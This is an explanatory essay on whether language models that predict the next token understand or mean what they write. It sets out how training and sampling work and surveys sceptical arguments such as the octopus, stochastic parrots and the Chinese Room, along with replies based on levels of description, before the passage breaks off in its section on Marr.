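# "It's just predicting": whether a system that predicts what a person would write understands or intends it

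## What language models predict, and what it is to understand or intend

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT and similar assistants, which run on such models, can answer questions, write software and hold conversations. Their fluency has revived an old dispute about whether a machine could understand language or intend anything by it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins with Descartes, who thought it inconceivable that a machine could give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it. Machines now do roughly that, and much of the remaining scepticism rests on how they produce their answers.

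### The objection

In its plain form, the objection is that a language model is only predicting what a person would write, so it does not understand what it writes and does not mean anything by it. Spelled out as an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers train a language model to predict the next piece of text.
2. So predicting the next piece of text is all that the model does.
3. A system can predict what a person would write without understanding the words or intending anything by them.
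4. If everything a system does can go on without understanding or intention, there is no reason to credit the system with either.
5. So there is no reason to think that a language model understands or intends anything it writes.

People often draw the stronger conclusion that the model definitely lacks both, which takes more than the absence of a reason to believe otherwise.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reject the argument and quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as someone who accepts premise 2: "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does." Shanahan adds that such prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not met before, so his remark does not by itself belittle what models can do. Grzankowski and colleagues also distinguish the objection from the charge that models are "stochastic parrots",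 Bender and colleagues' (2021) phrase for systems that produce strings without knowing what they mean. A system that predicts words could, at least in principle, also use them meaningfully, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything.

The objection is a claim of the form "it isn't really doing X, it's just doing Y", where Y is a true description at a lower level. One could equally say that the model is just multiplying matrices.

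### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. In the transformer, the dominant design, each layer adds information from other relevant tokens to a token's list. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets the model connect "it" with "class". After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

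The arithmetic depends on the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers run the model over an enormous body of mostly human text and score its probabilities against the token that actually came next. The score is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, averaged over all the tokens. Take the sentence "Snow is cold." and suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives these probabilities:

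| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability given to it | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | is | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Snow is | cold | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Snow is cold | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The average loss is 1.77, and more than half of it comes from "cold", to which the model assigned a low probability. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. If the probability of "cold" rises to 0.10, the loss on that token falls to 2.30 and the average to 1.54.

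No model can bring the loss to zero on ordinary text, because people continue the same words, such as "Snow is", in many ways. Over a large corpus, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If "cold" follows "Snow is" in 8% of cases, the model does best by giving it a probability of 0.08. The loss doesn't measure whether a continuation is true or what the writer had in mind.

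A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a separate rule picks one. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) stresses the difference between the probabilities a model has learned and any text the rule produces. Suppose that after "Snow is" the model gives "falling" a probability of 0.40 and "cold" 0.05. A greedy rule always picks the most probable token, here "falling". Plain sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "cold" about once in twenty tries. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares and rescales them, which raises the odds of "falling" over "cold" from 8:1 to 64:1. Lin attributes much of the bland tone of chatbots to product choices of this kind.

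The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Calling this "prediction" obscures how it differs from pretraining, where the real next token was already there in a document somebody had written. When a chatbot answers a new question, no such document exists, and the token the program picks becomes the next part of the text.

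A model fresh from pretraining continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given the question "Why is snow white?", it may well continue with more quiz questions. Post-training changes what earns a reward. Engineers first train the model on example dialogues, usually with the same next-token loss but on answers that somebody selected. People then rank alternative answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they ranked highly more probable. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the reward often depends on whether the final answer is correct. These rewards are given for a whole answer, which does not have to match any existing text. Lin points out that these procedures change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so post-training is not a separate filter that could be removed. After post-training, a token's probability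 is no longer simply an estimate of how often people would write it, though people dispute whether the system is now doing something other than predicting.

A language model's text can cause actions when another program runs it as a command. An agent, in the sense now common in the field, is a model run in a loop. The surrounding program carries out some of the model's outputs, such as a database search or a line of code, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. Each call to the model still returns probabilities for the next token. Lin's example is GeneGPT, a system that lets a language model query genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, against 0.00 to 0.44 for language models without tools. The lower scores come from several models, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the tools add.

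### Three things "it predicts" can mean

"It predicts the next token" can describe a model's training objective, the form of its output, or the process inside it.

As a description of the training objective, "it's just predicting" is true of pretraining but only partly true of post-training. It describes how the model was trained. Training keeps whatever changes to the weights lower the loss, however they do so.

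"It's just predicting" is true of every model described above, including one that runs as an agent, if it describes only the form of the output. But it explains little about where the output comes from. A paralysed patient who dictates a letter one character at a time also communicates through a very narrow channel, and nobody would judge her understanding by it.

Very different computations could lead from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner deny that language models literally work this way, because the models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. People can still disagree about what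 the models do instead. Millière and Buckner borrow Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that depend on particular contents and computations that run the same way whatever the subject. For example, a model might produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" because it has learned an association between those particular words. It might, in principle, complete "If it rains, the match is off. It is raining, so" by a general procedure for drawing conclusions from conditionals.

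People who press the objection often move from one of these statements to another without noticing. Premise 1 is about the training objective. Premise 2 is an engineering fact if it concerns only the form of the output, but the conclusion follows only if premise 2 also means that nothing in the model's inner process might count as understanding. Engineers know the objective and the output format for certain because they chose both, but they have to investigate the inner process. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "pretrained to predict tokens" to "does nothing but predict tokens" the redescription fallacy.

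It is a mistake to infer from the training objective alone that a model's inner process is shallow, but pointing this out does not show that models understand anything. A sceptic can still claim that the process is shallow, for instance that models only fill in the gaps between memorised examples. That claim might be right, but it needs evidence from trained models. People make a similar mistake in the other direction when they infer a mind from fluent output alone.

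### Understanding

How much premise 3 supports the argument depends on what understanding is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls the concept "protean", and at least three ideas of it matter here. The sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" may help illustrate them.

On one view, understanding is an ability. Someone understands the claim if she can answer new questions about it, notice false versions of it and apply it when cooking at altitude. Lin uses "functional understanding" for a similar idea, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. A few right answers don't establish this ability, because the test questions may have been in the model's training data. The model must also be able to answer reworded questions. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems could still fail on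 variants of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, also appeals to ability in an account of understanding why something happens. One must both have the correct explanation and grasp it, and to grasp a property is roughly to be able to recognise instances of it. A pupil who recites "because the air pressure is lower" but could not tell low pressure from high in any actual case has the explanation but does not grasp it.

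Understanding can also mean grasping meaning, which is usually the sense intended when we ask whether someone understands a sentence. A person may know what the sentence about boiling water means without knowing why it is true. Philosophers disagree about whether to explain meaning or understanding first. *Meaning and understanding* (Rumfitt, 1998) describes one school that treats questions about meaning as questions about understanding, and a rival approach that explains meaning in other terms, such as truth or inference, and then treats understanding as correctly recovering that meaning.

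Lastly, understanding a subject can mean having a model of it, an internal representation whose parts relate to one another as the subject's parts do. Under Millière and Buckner's minimal definition, a "world model" must preserve the structure of what it represents, and the system's behaviour must depend on the model. Some cognitive scientists also require that the system be able to run the model "offline" to work out what would happen in cases it has not met. For example, someone with a model of how pressure affects boiling can work out that water boils at a higher temperature in a sealed pressure cooker, even if she has never read that it does.

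Premise 3 looks weakest if understanding is an ability, because predicting the right words across enough unfamiliar cases may be an exercise of that ability. It is stronger if understanding means grasping what words mean, because a system that has only processed text may lack whatever connects words to things. If understanding requires a model of the subject, the premise doesn't settle whether a system understands, because a system that predicts text might or might not have one.

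### Intention and communicative intention

We talk about intention in several ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009): we intend to do things later, we do one thing with the intention of achieving another, and we do things intentionally. The philosopher Michael Bratman starts from intentions for the future. His *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) argues that people are planning creatures and that intentions are distinctive states of mind, which we should not reduce to desires and beliefs. He can reasonably want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but he cannot reasonably intend both, because intentions have to fit together into a plan that could succeed if his beliefs are true.

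Bratman's later book, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that intentions control conduct, resist reconsideration and guide reasoning about how to carry them out. An intention in this sense is a commitment to bring something about. Someone who intends an end and believes that a certain step is necessary for it is under rational pressure to intend that step too.

Doing something intentionally is not quite the same as intending to do it. Bratman imagines someone playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, who knows that the machines make it impossible to hit both targets. He sensibly tries for both and hits one. Bratman argues that he hits it intentionally but did not intend to hit it. If he had, he would by symmetry have intended to hit the other as well, which would be irrational, and he does not seem irrational. Hugh McCann objected that this account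 multiplies intention-like states, and philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe instead tie intention to the agent's knowledge of what she is doing. But if Bratman is right, skilfully achieving a goal does not prove that the agent had a settled plan to reach it.

His account suits questions about machines because it defines intention largely by the role intention plays in planning, which we can look for in a system's behavior. But a language model's weights stay fixed during use, so whatever carries a plan from one token to the next must be in the text so far or in what the model computes from it.

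Meaning something to somebody requires a more specific kind of intention. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) contrasted spots that mean measles with three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full. The spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, but the rings can mean the bus is full even when it isn't, if the conductor has made a mistake.

Intending to produce a belief is not enough for the kind of meaning that the bell has and the spots lack. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder wants the detective to suspect its owner, but tells the detective nothing. Grice then compares two ways of informing Mr. X that another man has been too familiar with his wife. A photograph would arouse his suspicions even if he came across it by accident. A drawing will do so only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle. On Grice's account, then, to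 mean something by an utterance is to have a communicative intention, which is an intention to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognition of that intention. Grice adds that the recognition must give the audience a reason to respond and not merely cause the response.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* places the distinction between what a speaker means on an occasion and what a sentence means in general at the root of Grice's theory. If a chatbot produces "Snow is cold", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning, but that doesn't settle whether anyone, or anything, meant something by it. Grice noticed that traffic lights are an awkward case. A change to red means that the traffic is to stop, yet it would be unnatural to say that somebody meant this by the change, although the light's meaning still seems to refer in some way to somebody's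 intentions. A sceptic could say that a chatbot's sentences are similar, in that they have a meaning although nobody meant anything by them.

### Aboutness and consciousness

Philosophers also use "intentional" in a technical sense that has little to do with purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about things or to represent them. A belief that it is raining is intentional in this sense because it is about the rain, even if nobody holds it on purpose. Intentions, hopes and fears have intentionality too. Evidence that a state inside a language model represents something, such as the subject of a sentence, would therefore bear on whether the model's states are about anything, but it would not show that the model is trying to achieve anything.

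Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, is a separate question, because the definitions above do not mention consciousness. Grice said he did not mean to fill all our talking with complicated psychological occurrences, and Bratman defines intentions by their role in planning. Millière and Buckner hold that even if systems built on language models have some limited agency, it does not follow that they are conscious. The usual arguments against machine consciousness also involve other issues, such as whether it needs a living, metabolising body, or whether the transformer lacks the feedback loops that leading theories require.

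Some people think that nobody really understands "cold" without having felt it. Lin leaves room for this view by distinguishing functional understanding, which he grants to current models within limits, from human-like, experiential understanding, which he denies them. But anyone who counts only the experiential kind as real doesn't need the argument from prediction, because by that standard a machine that worked in an entirely different way would also lack understanding if it felt nothing.

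## The view that predicting text is not meaning anything by it

People who deny that language models mean what they write do so for different reasons. Some think text alone lacks something a learner would need. Others think no computer program could understand anything, or that a sentence has no meaning unless somebody intends it to. A reply that answers one of these arguments may not answer another.

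### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding), claim that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

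M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. People do this using a second relation, C, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same in every context. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera", the conventional meaning conveys only part of the request, and the listener has to guess from the situation that the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat.

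Text contains the expressions but not the intents or the conventional meanings. So, Bender and Koller argue, a system that sees only text has nothing from which to learn either relation. They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable:

1. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will reply to A.
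2. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. He gets away with small talk, which only has to be coherent.
3. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to praise messages like this one, so O replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she does all the work of making sense of the reply.
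4. A bear chases A, who has some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. O cannot help, and A would find him out if the bear did not eat her first.

Bender and Koller claim both that O would eventually fail and that O means nothing even by its successful replies. To support the first claim, they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a well-known model of the time, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

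Recent evidence counts against the first claim. Current chatbots give sensible answers about bears and catapults, and Millière and Buckner report that leading models match or exceed human performance on tests of graduate-level science and programming. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that O might respond sensibly if it had enough text. They replied that people constantly have new things to communicate, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. This assumes that a system without meaning has to rely on memorising, but models rely on it only in part.

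Bender and Koller also considered translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. One could likewise say of any task a model masters that it does not require understanding. Each time someone does, the octopus example becomes less useful for predicting what models will be unable to do, and the argument depends more on the second claim.

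Bender and Koller also apply the argument only to systems trained solely to predict strings, which is a narrower claim than people often suppose. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program, though it has never seen what any program does. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes unit tests, which state the output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to interpret these tests could conceivably learn what Java means, but said it would then be learning from more than form. Today's chatbots arguably learn from more than form too, at least when the reward in post-training depends on whether a program works.

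They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television do not pick up German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from television or radio. This is good evidence about children but weaker evidence about language models, which learn from orders of magnitude more words than any child hears.

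### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) took the argument to a much wider audience. It defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" (quoted in the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*). It describes human language use as taking place between people who have communicative intents and share common ground, and who know that they share it (reproduced in the blog post *Text generated by an LM is not grounded in communicative intent*). The paper argues that a model's text has no such intent behind it, and that readers find meaning in it anyway because they are used to reading text that somebody meant.

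This debunking explanation gives a reason why chatbots would seem to mean things even if they did not, so the impression alone is poor evidence that they do. It doesn't show that the impression is false, since readers bring the same habit to a friend's letter and are right to think the friend meant something by it.

Another response is that meaning does not always need an author's intention. *Mapping Latent Spaces*, an essay on what language models offer historical research, observes that historians already find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins that never had a single author with a clear purpose. That seems right, but a sceptic can agree, because a historian can learn from a ruin without concluding that the ruin was telling her anything.

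*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues, fairly, that nobody defined the phrase clearly, so the critique is refuted on some readings and still valid on others. It is false of current models if "stitching together" means pasting fragments of the training data, but a model's ability to produce new wording does not by itself refute the claim that nobody intends to communicate by the text. Bender still holds the view. Her *Media* page lists a March 2026 article, written with Alex Hanna, whose Italian title describes ChatGPT as seeming intelligent without really being so. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the phrase was never an insult and only ever referred to language models that generate synthetic text, not to all of AI.

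### The Chinese Room and simulated intelligence

An older argument applies even if the training data leave nothing out. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a set of rules written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters to those in his rules, copies out the characters the rules prescribe and passes them back. The people outside think he is fluent, but he does not understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program works on syntax (the form and arrangement of symbols) and understanding requires semantics (what the symbols mean).

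Bender and Koller point out that Searle's Chinese Room differs from their octopus thought experiment. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, whereas they expect a system with access only to the form of language to fail a sensitive enough test. Better chatbots are therefore evidence against their argument but not against Searle's.

The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, and if anything there understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and notes. Likewise, a chatbot's understanding, if it has any, would belong to the whole system and not to the chip that multiplies its numbers. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would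 then contain two sets of processes. If someone asked in Chinese about his childhood, the rules might produce an answer quite unlike the one he would give in English, and he would not know what it said. So what the man is aware of is poor evidence of what the system understands. This blocks Searle's inference, but it gives no reason to think that the system understands anything.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues for a conclusion like Searle's about the newest models. He is responding to a *Nature* article by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who claim that AI clearly does have human-level intelligence. They use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Feser objects that this definition is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence". He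 also thinks it is too broad to distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, much as "yellowish metal" is too broad to distinguish gold from pyrite. In his view, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another, and our abilities in mathematics and language are results of intelligence rather than what it consists in.

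Feser then compares AI to stage magic. However astonishing Penn and Teller's tricks are, we know they are not real magic, because sleight of hand is not the kind of method that could produce real magic. AI programs, he argues, respond only to the physical properties of symbols. The string "love" usually goes with the concept of love, so a program that handles the string well can produce what a person might write. More data and better algorithms would only make the simulation more convincing. Feser considers this a conceptual point about the methods, so he sees no need to weigh it against evidence of what models can do.

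He has a point about the definition, since listing tasks doesn't explain what it takes to do them intelligently. The analogy is less persuasive. We know that a conjuror's methods cannot produce real magic, but people disagree about whether the right kind of physical process can produce understanding. A commenter under Feser's post asked how people come to grasp meanings, given that they too learn language from physical signals. Someone who believes that the human intellect is not wholly physical can answer this, but the argument then rests on a theory of the human mind, and it would apply equally to a computer that did not predict anything.

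### What a question to a model asks

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) suggests that when we give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and get back "Neil Armstrong", we have in an important sense asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given how words are distributed in the vast body of public text. The same is true if we enter "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" and get "the Shire". It matters a great deal to us that one answer concerns a real event and the other a novel, but the model performs the same task in both cases. Shanahan thinks that training on human ratings changes the question only slightly, so that we are asking for the most likely continuation that users and raters would approve of.

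He then compares a person, Bob, with BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model. Alice asks both which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob knows that Alice asked and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he intends to inform her. BOT has no such intent. It also doesn't, properly speaking, know where Burundi is, because knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is not the same as knowing a fact about Africa. Similarly, someone who knows that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" may know only the words of a rhyme.

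The rhyme shows that a system can predict words without knowing any fact they state, but it doesn't show that a model always predicts this way. When a question is new, a system may be able to find the most likely continuation only by working out the answer. Shanahan grants that models can solve unfamiliar problems, but says that the mechanisms inside a model, "whatever they are", cannot be sensitive to whether its sentences are true. This claim is stronger than his account of the task can support, and testing it depends partly on research into what happens inside models.

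In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that his earlier paper was about how we should use words, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein. He regrets some of his wording and rejects the common reading that he was calling a chatbot nothing more than a next-token predictor. When he says that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" is not always an appropriate word for what they say, even where it would be if a person said the same thing.

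### Intention as a condition of literal meaning

It would be possible to hold that a chatbot means nothing by its sentences while the sentences keep their ordinary English meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and deny that the sentences have any literal meaning at all. They rely on two premises:

1. The outputs of a language model have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intention.
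2. Language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind.

They support the first premise with cases like this one. Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally take her to be saying something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge what she said to be false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because Sita intended it to, even though it was reasonable to interpret her differently. They also think the speaker's intention determines who was wearing whose glasses in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses."

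Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that intentions matter even for the many sentences that do not seem ambiguous in this way, because any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and a speaker's intentions help determine whose conventions apply. In "There is something in the boot", "boot" can refer to part of a car in British English but refers to footwear in Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require speakers to think about conventions while talking. The intention can be implicit, and it is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says what she does. This makes the first premise easier to believe, but it also makes it easier for a model to have the right kind of intention.

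Their case for the second premise is mostly about how models work. A program divides text into tokens based on how often strings of characters occur, not what they mean. It encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or sport. The transformer design works equally well on images or proteins, so they see no way for a model to detect that its numbers stand for language. Engineers train the model to predict tokens from start to finish, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

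The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of the process. Later layers adjust the numbers to the context, so "bat" in a text about caves can end up with quite different numbers from "bat" in a text about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that any set of such lists is open to infinitely many interpretations, but one could say the same about patterns of activity in Sita's brain. In her case, they rely on her concepts corresponding to the words she understands and explaining what she says. We would need to investigate whether anything in a model plays a similar part, and the way the text was divided up does not settle it. For their last reason, they infer what the model is trying to do from what it was trained to do, which is another case of the redescription fallacy.

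The conclusion is also hard to accept. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about what "bat" means in that answer. Readers give it an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and likely to teach them something. This explains why chatbots are useful even if their outputs are meaningless. It also means that a chatbot's answer is not testimony, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how people gain knowledge from it.

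### Words that refer through a community

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion conflicts with a popular theory of how words come to refer to things. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) introduce the theory with two ways someone might come across the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail in that shape. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends it in a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong, because Gödel proved the result.

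The ants have said nothing, whereas Luke has said something false about Peano, even though he has never met Peano and his only substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead. On the externalist theory that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, Luke's word refers to Peano because of the name's history in the community from which Luke picked it up, not because of any experience or accurate knowledge of the man. Similarly, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to people who can.

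If this is right, a model's training data are more than mere form, because the words in them have histories that lead back to people and things. A word can inherit its reference from such a history even if its user has no access to that history. The octopus's "coconut" might then refer to coconuts even though he could not pick one out. Mandelkern and Linzen think the real issue is whether a model belongs to the community whose words it uses. They say models look much closer to Luke than to the ants, but they do not claim to have a decisive argument.

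Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as before. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very slight, since many speakers could not describe it, and they see no clear argument that models lack it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention to talk as the community does would not be enough. English speakers use "bat" for both an animal and a piece of sports equipment, and millions of people are called Muhammad, so something more specific has to determine which one a speaker means.

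Some philosophers have tried to explain how a model's words could refer to things without the model intending them to. Millière and Buckner describe Koch's proposal that a model's design can take the place of intention, because engineers build models to continue the patterns of past usage. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a reference. These proposals work best for names that people already use. They work less well when a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and invents a name for one of its parts, because that name has no earlier use from which to inherit a reference. Lederman and Mahowald, who raised this problem, suggest that we may have to credit models with intentions if doing so best explains their behaviour.

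Much of the original objection would remain even if Mandelkern and Linzen were entirely right, because they set aside whether the model itself, as distinct from its words, refers to anything. On their view, a chatbot's sentence about Peano does refer to Peano and is false. That would refute the claim that such sentences are meaningless, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot was telling anybody anything.

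### Images, tools and bodies

Many current models take in images as well as text, and some act through tools. How much this matters depends on the argument. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning to the extent that its data represent what people are trying to communicate. They mention photographs and records of whether a conversation succeeded as promising additions to text.

Shanahan thinks talk of belief becomes more appropriate by degrees. He finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare language model, which does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system. A chatbot at least does something, but it cannot go and look if we ask whether a pot across the room is full of water. He thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations in which a person finds something out, as by looking in the pot, and changes what she says as a result. He sees less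 need for caution as developers add vision, then the ability to fetch web pages or run code, and finally a body in a real or virtual world. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and withdraws its claim that the program works is doing something rather like looking in the pot.

Shanahan had reservations about the systems of 2022. A model that had learned from a fixed collection of pictures and text might produce "dog" because it had detected the kennel rather than the dog. SayCan, a robot that used a language model to choose its next action, checked with its sensors whether the action was possible, but it used language only to take instructions and describe what it was doing. Engineers can test for and reduce these limitations, for example by showing a model pictures in which dogs and kennels appear separately.

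No such improvement would satisfy Searle or Feser. Searle considered a robot with a camera and replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room for the man to handle by more rules. Much of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case also applies to images, since a transformer receives them as lists of numbers too. But the optic nerve delivers only electrical signals to the brain, so anyone who argues this way needs to explain what makes our case different. Searle answered that brains have causal powers that no program has merely by being a program, and he left it to science to find out what they are.

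## The view that a lower-level description does not exclude a higher-level one

Some people accept the sceptics' account of how a language model works but reject the sceptics' conclusion. They agree that a model predicts tokens but object to the word "just", because predicting tokens could be how the model does something else, such as answering a question.

### The pattern and its history

Cleo Nardo's essay *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y* describes the general pattern. X is usually something impressive that people do, such as writing poetry, planning or understanding concepts. Y is something dull that computers do, such as multiplying matrices, searching a tree or sampling from a distribution. Nardo strings several such claims together, roughly as follows:

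1. The machine only changes voltages in transistors, so it isn't multiplying matrices.
2. It only multiplies matrices, so it isn't predicting pixels.
3. It only predicts pixels, so it isn't learning that dogs have fur.
4. It only learns that dogs have fur, so it isn't inferring what causes what.

How impressive an activity sounds depends on what we compare it with, since multiplying matrices sounds impressive in the first claim and dull in the second. Nardo finds only the first claim even somewhat defensible. Voltages are physical facts about the machine, but the same string of bits could stand for a whole number, a word or a date, and the machine's physical state doesn't determine which. So anyone who grants that the machine multiplies matrices has already accepted a higher-level description, and Nardo sees no good reason to accept that one and reject the rest.

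Arguments of this form are older than computers. In 1714 Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as if in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception, so Leibniz concluded that a machine could not produce perception. But a visitor inside an enlarged calculator would not find a sum either, even though the calculator adds. In the twentieth century the physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay called the habit of concluding that a thing is nothing but its parts "nothing-buttery". An illuminated sign spells words even though an electrician can account for every bulb without mentioning them.

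### When two tasks are really one

Nardo proposes that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask whether a machine is "really doing" one or the other. A task here is a way of turning inputs into outputs. Task X reduces to task Y if, given any program that does Y, someone could write a second program that does X by calling the first and using little extra time, memory or other resources.

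For example, compare estimating how probable the next token is with estimating how probable a whole sentence is. In the invented figures used earlier for "Snow is cold.", a model gave "is" a probability of 0.20 after "Snow", then gave "cold" 0.05 and the full stop 0.50. Multiplying these gives the probability that the whole sentence follows from its first word:

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.005

So the whole-sentence task reduces to the next-token task. Now suppose a program estimates only the probabilities of longer strings. Among texts that begin with "Snow", it gives 0.20 to those that go on "is" and 0.01 to those that go on "is cold". Dividing gives the probability of "cold" after "Snow is":

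0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05

The next-token task therefore also reduces to the whole-sentence task. Someone who complains that a model is just predicting the next token, not judging whole sentences, hasn't identified any difference in what the model can do.

Few pairs of tasks reduce to each other in this way. One could multiply with a good enough text predictor by entering "7 × 5 =" and reading the next tokens, but a calculator is no help in continuing a sonnet. The third claim in Nardo's chain has the same problem. One could use a good pixel predictor to find out that dogs have fur, by covering part of a dog in a photograph and seeing what the program fills in, but knowing that dogs have fur isn't enough to predict the pixels. When the reduction runs only one way, we can't use the criterion to decide whether the machine is doing X.

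A reader of Nardo's essay objected on similar grounds that two descriptions rarely reduce exactly to each other, and that the differences matter in unusual cases. For example, the game engine Godot produces scenes that look roughly as if it were simulating light, but it takes shortcuts, so anyone who used it to predict how light passes through strange translucent materials would often be wrong. One reply was that every such description has limits, since a desktop computer doesn't multiply matrices in the sun's corona either. That is fair, but people disagree about how far a language model's apparent abilities extend, whereas they agree about where desktop computers stop working.

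The criterion also does not account for how a machine gets from input to output. People once expected that a machine would need general strategic thinking to play chess well, but engineers built excellent chess programs whose methods worked for nothing else. Another reader pointed out that it makes sense to say such a program isn't thinking strategically but just running a chess algorithm. Someone replied that it would be silly to say the program isn't playing chess but just searching a tree of possible moves. The program plays chess by searching the tree, but the search is not general strategic thinking and does not produce any.

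### Levels of description

A machine can do one task by doing another, quite different one. The neuroscientist David Marr developed this idea into a method for studying vision that describes the same system at three levels. The University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, summarise his example of a cash register.

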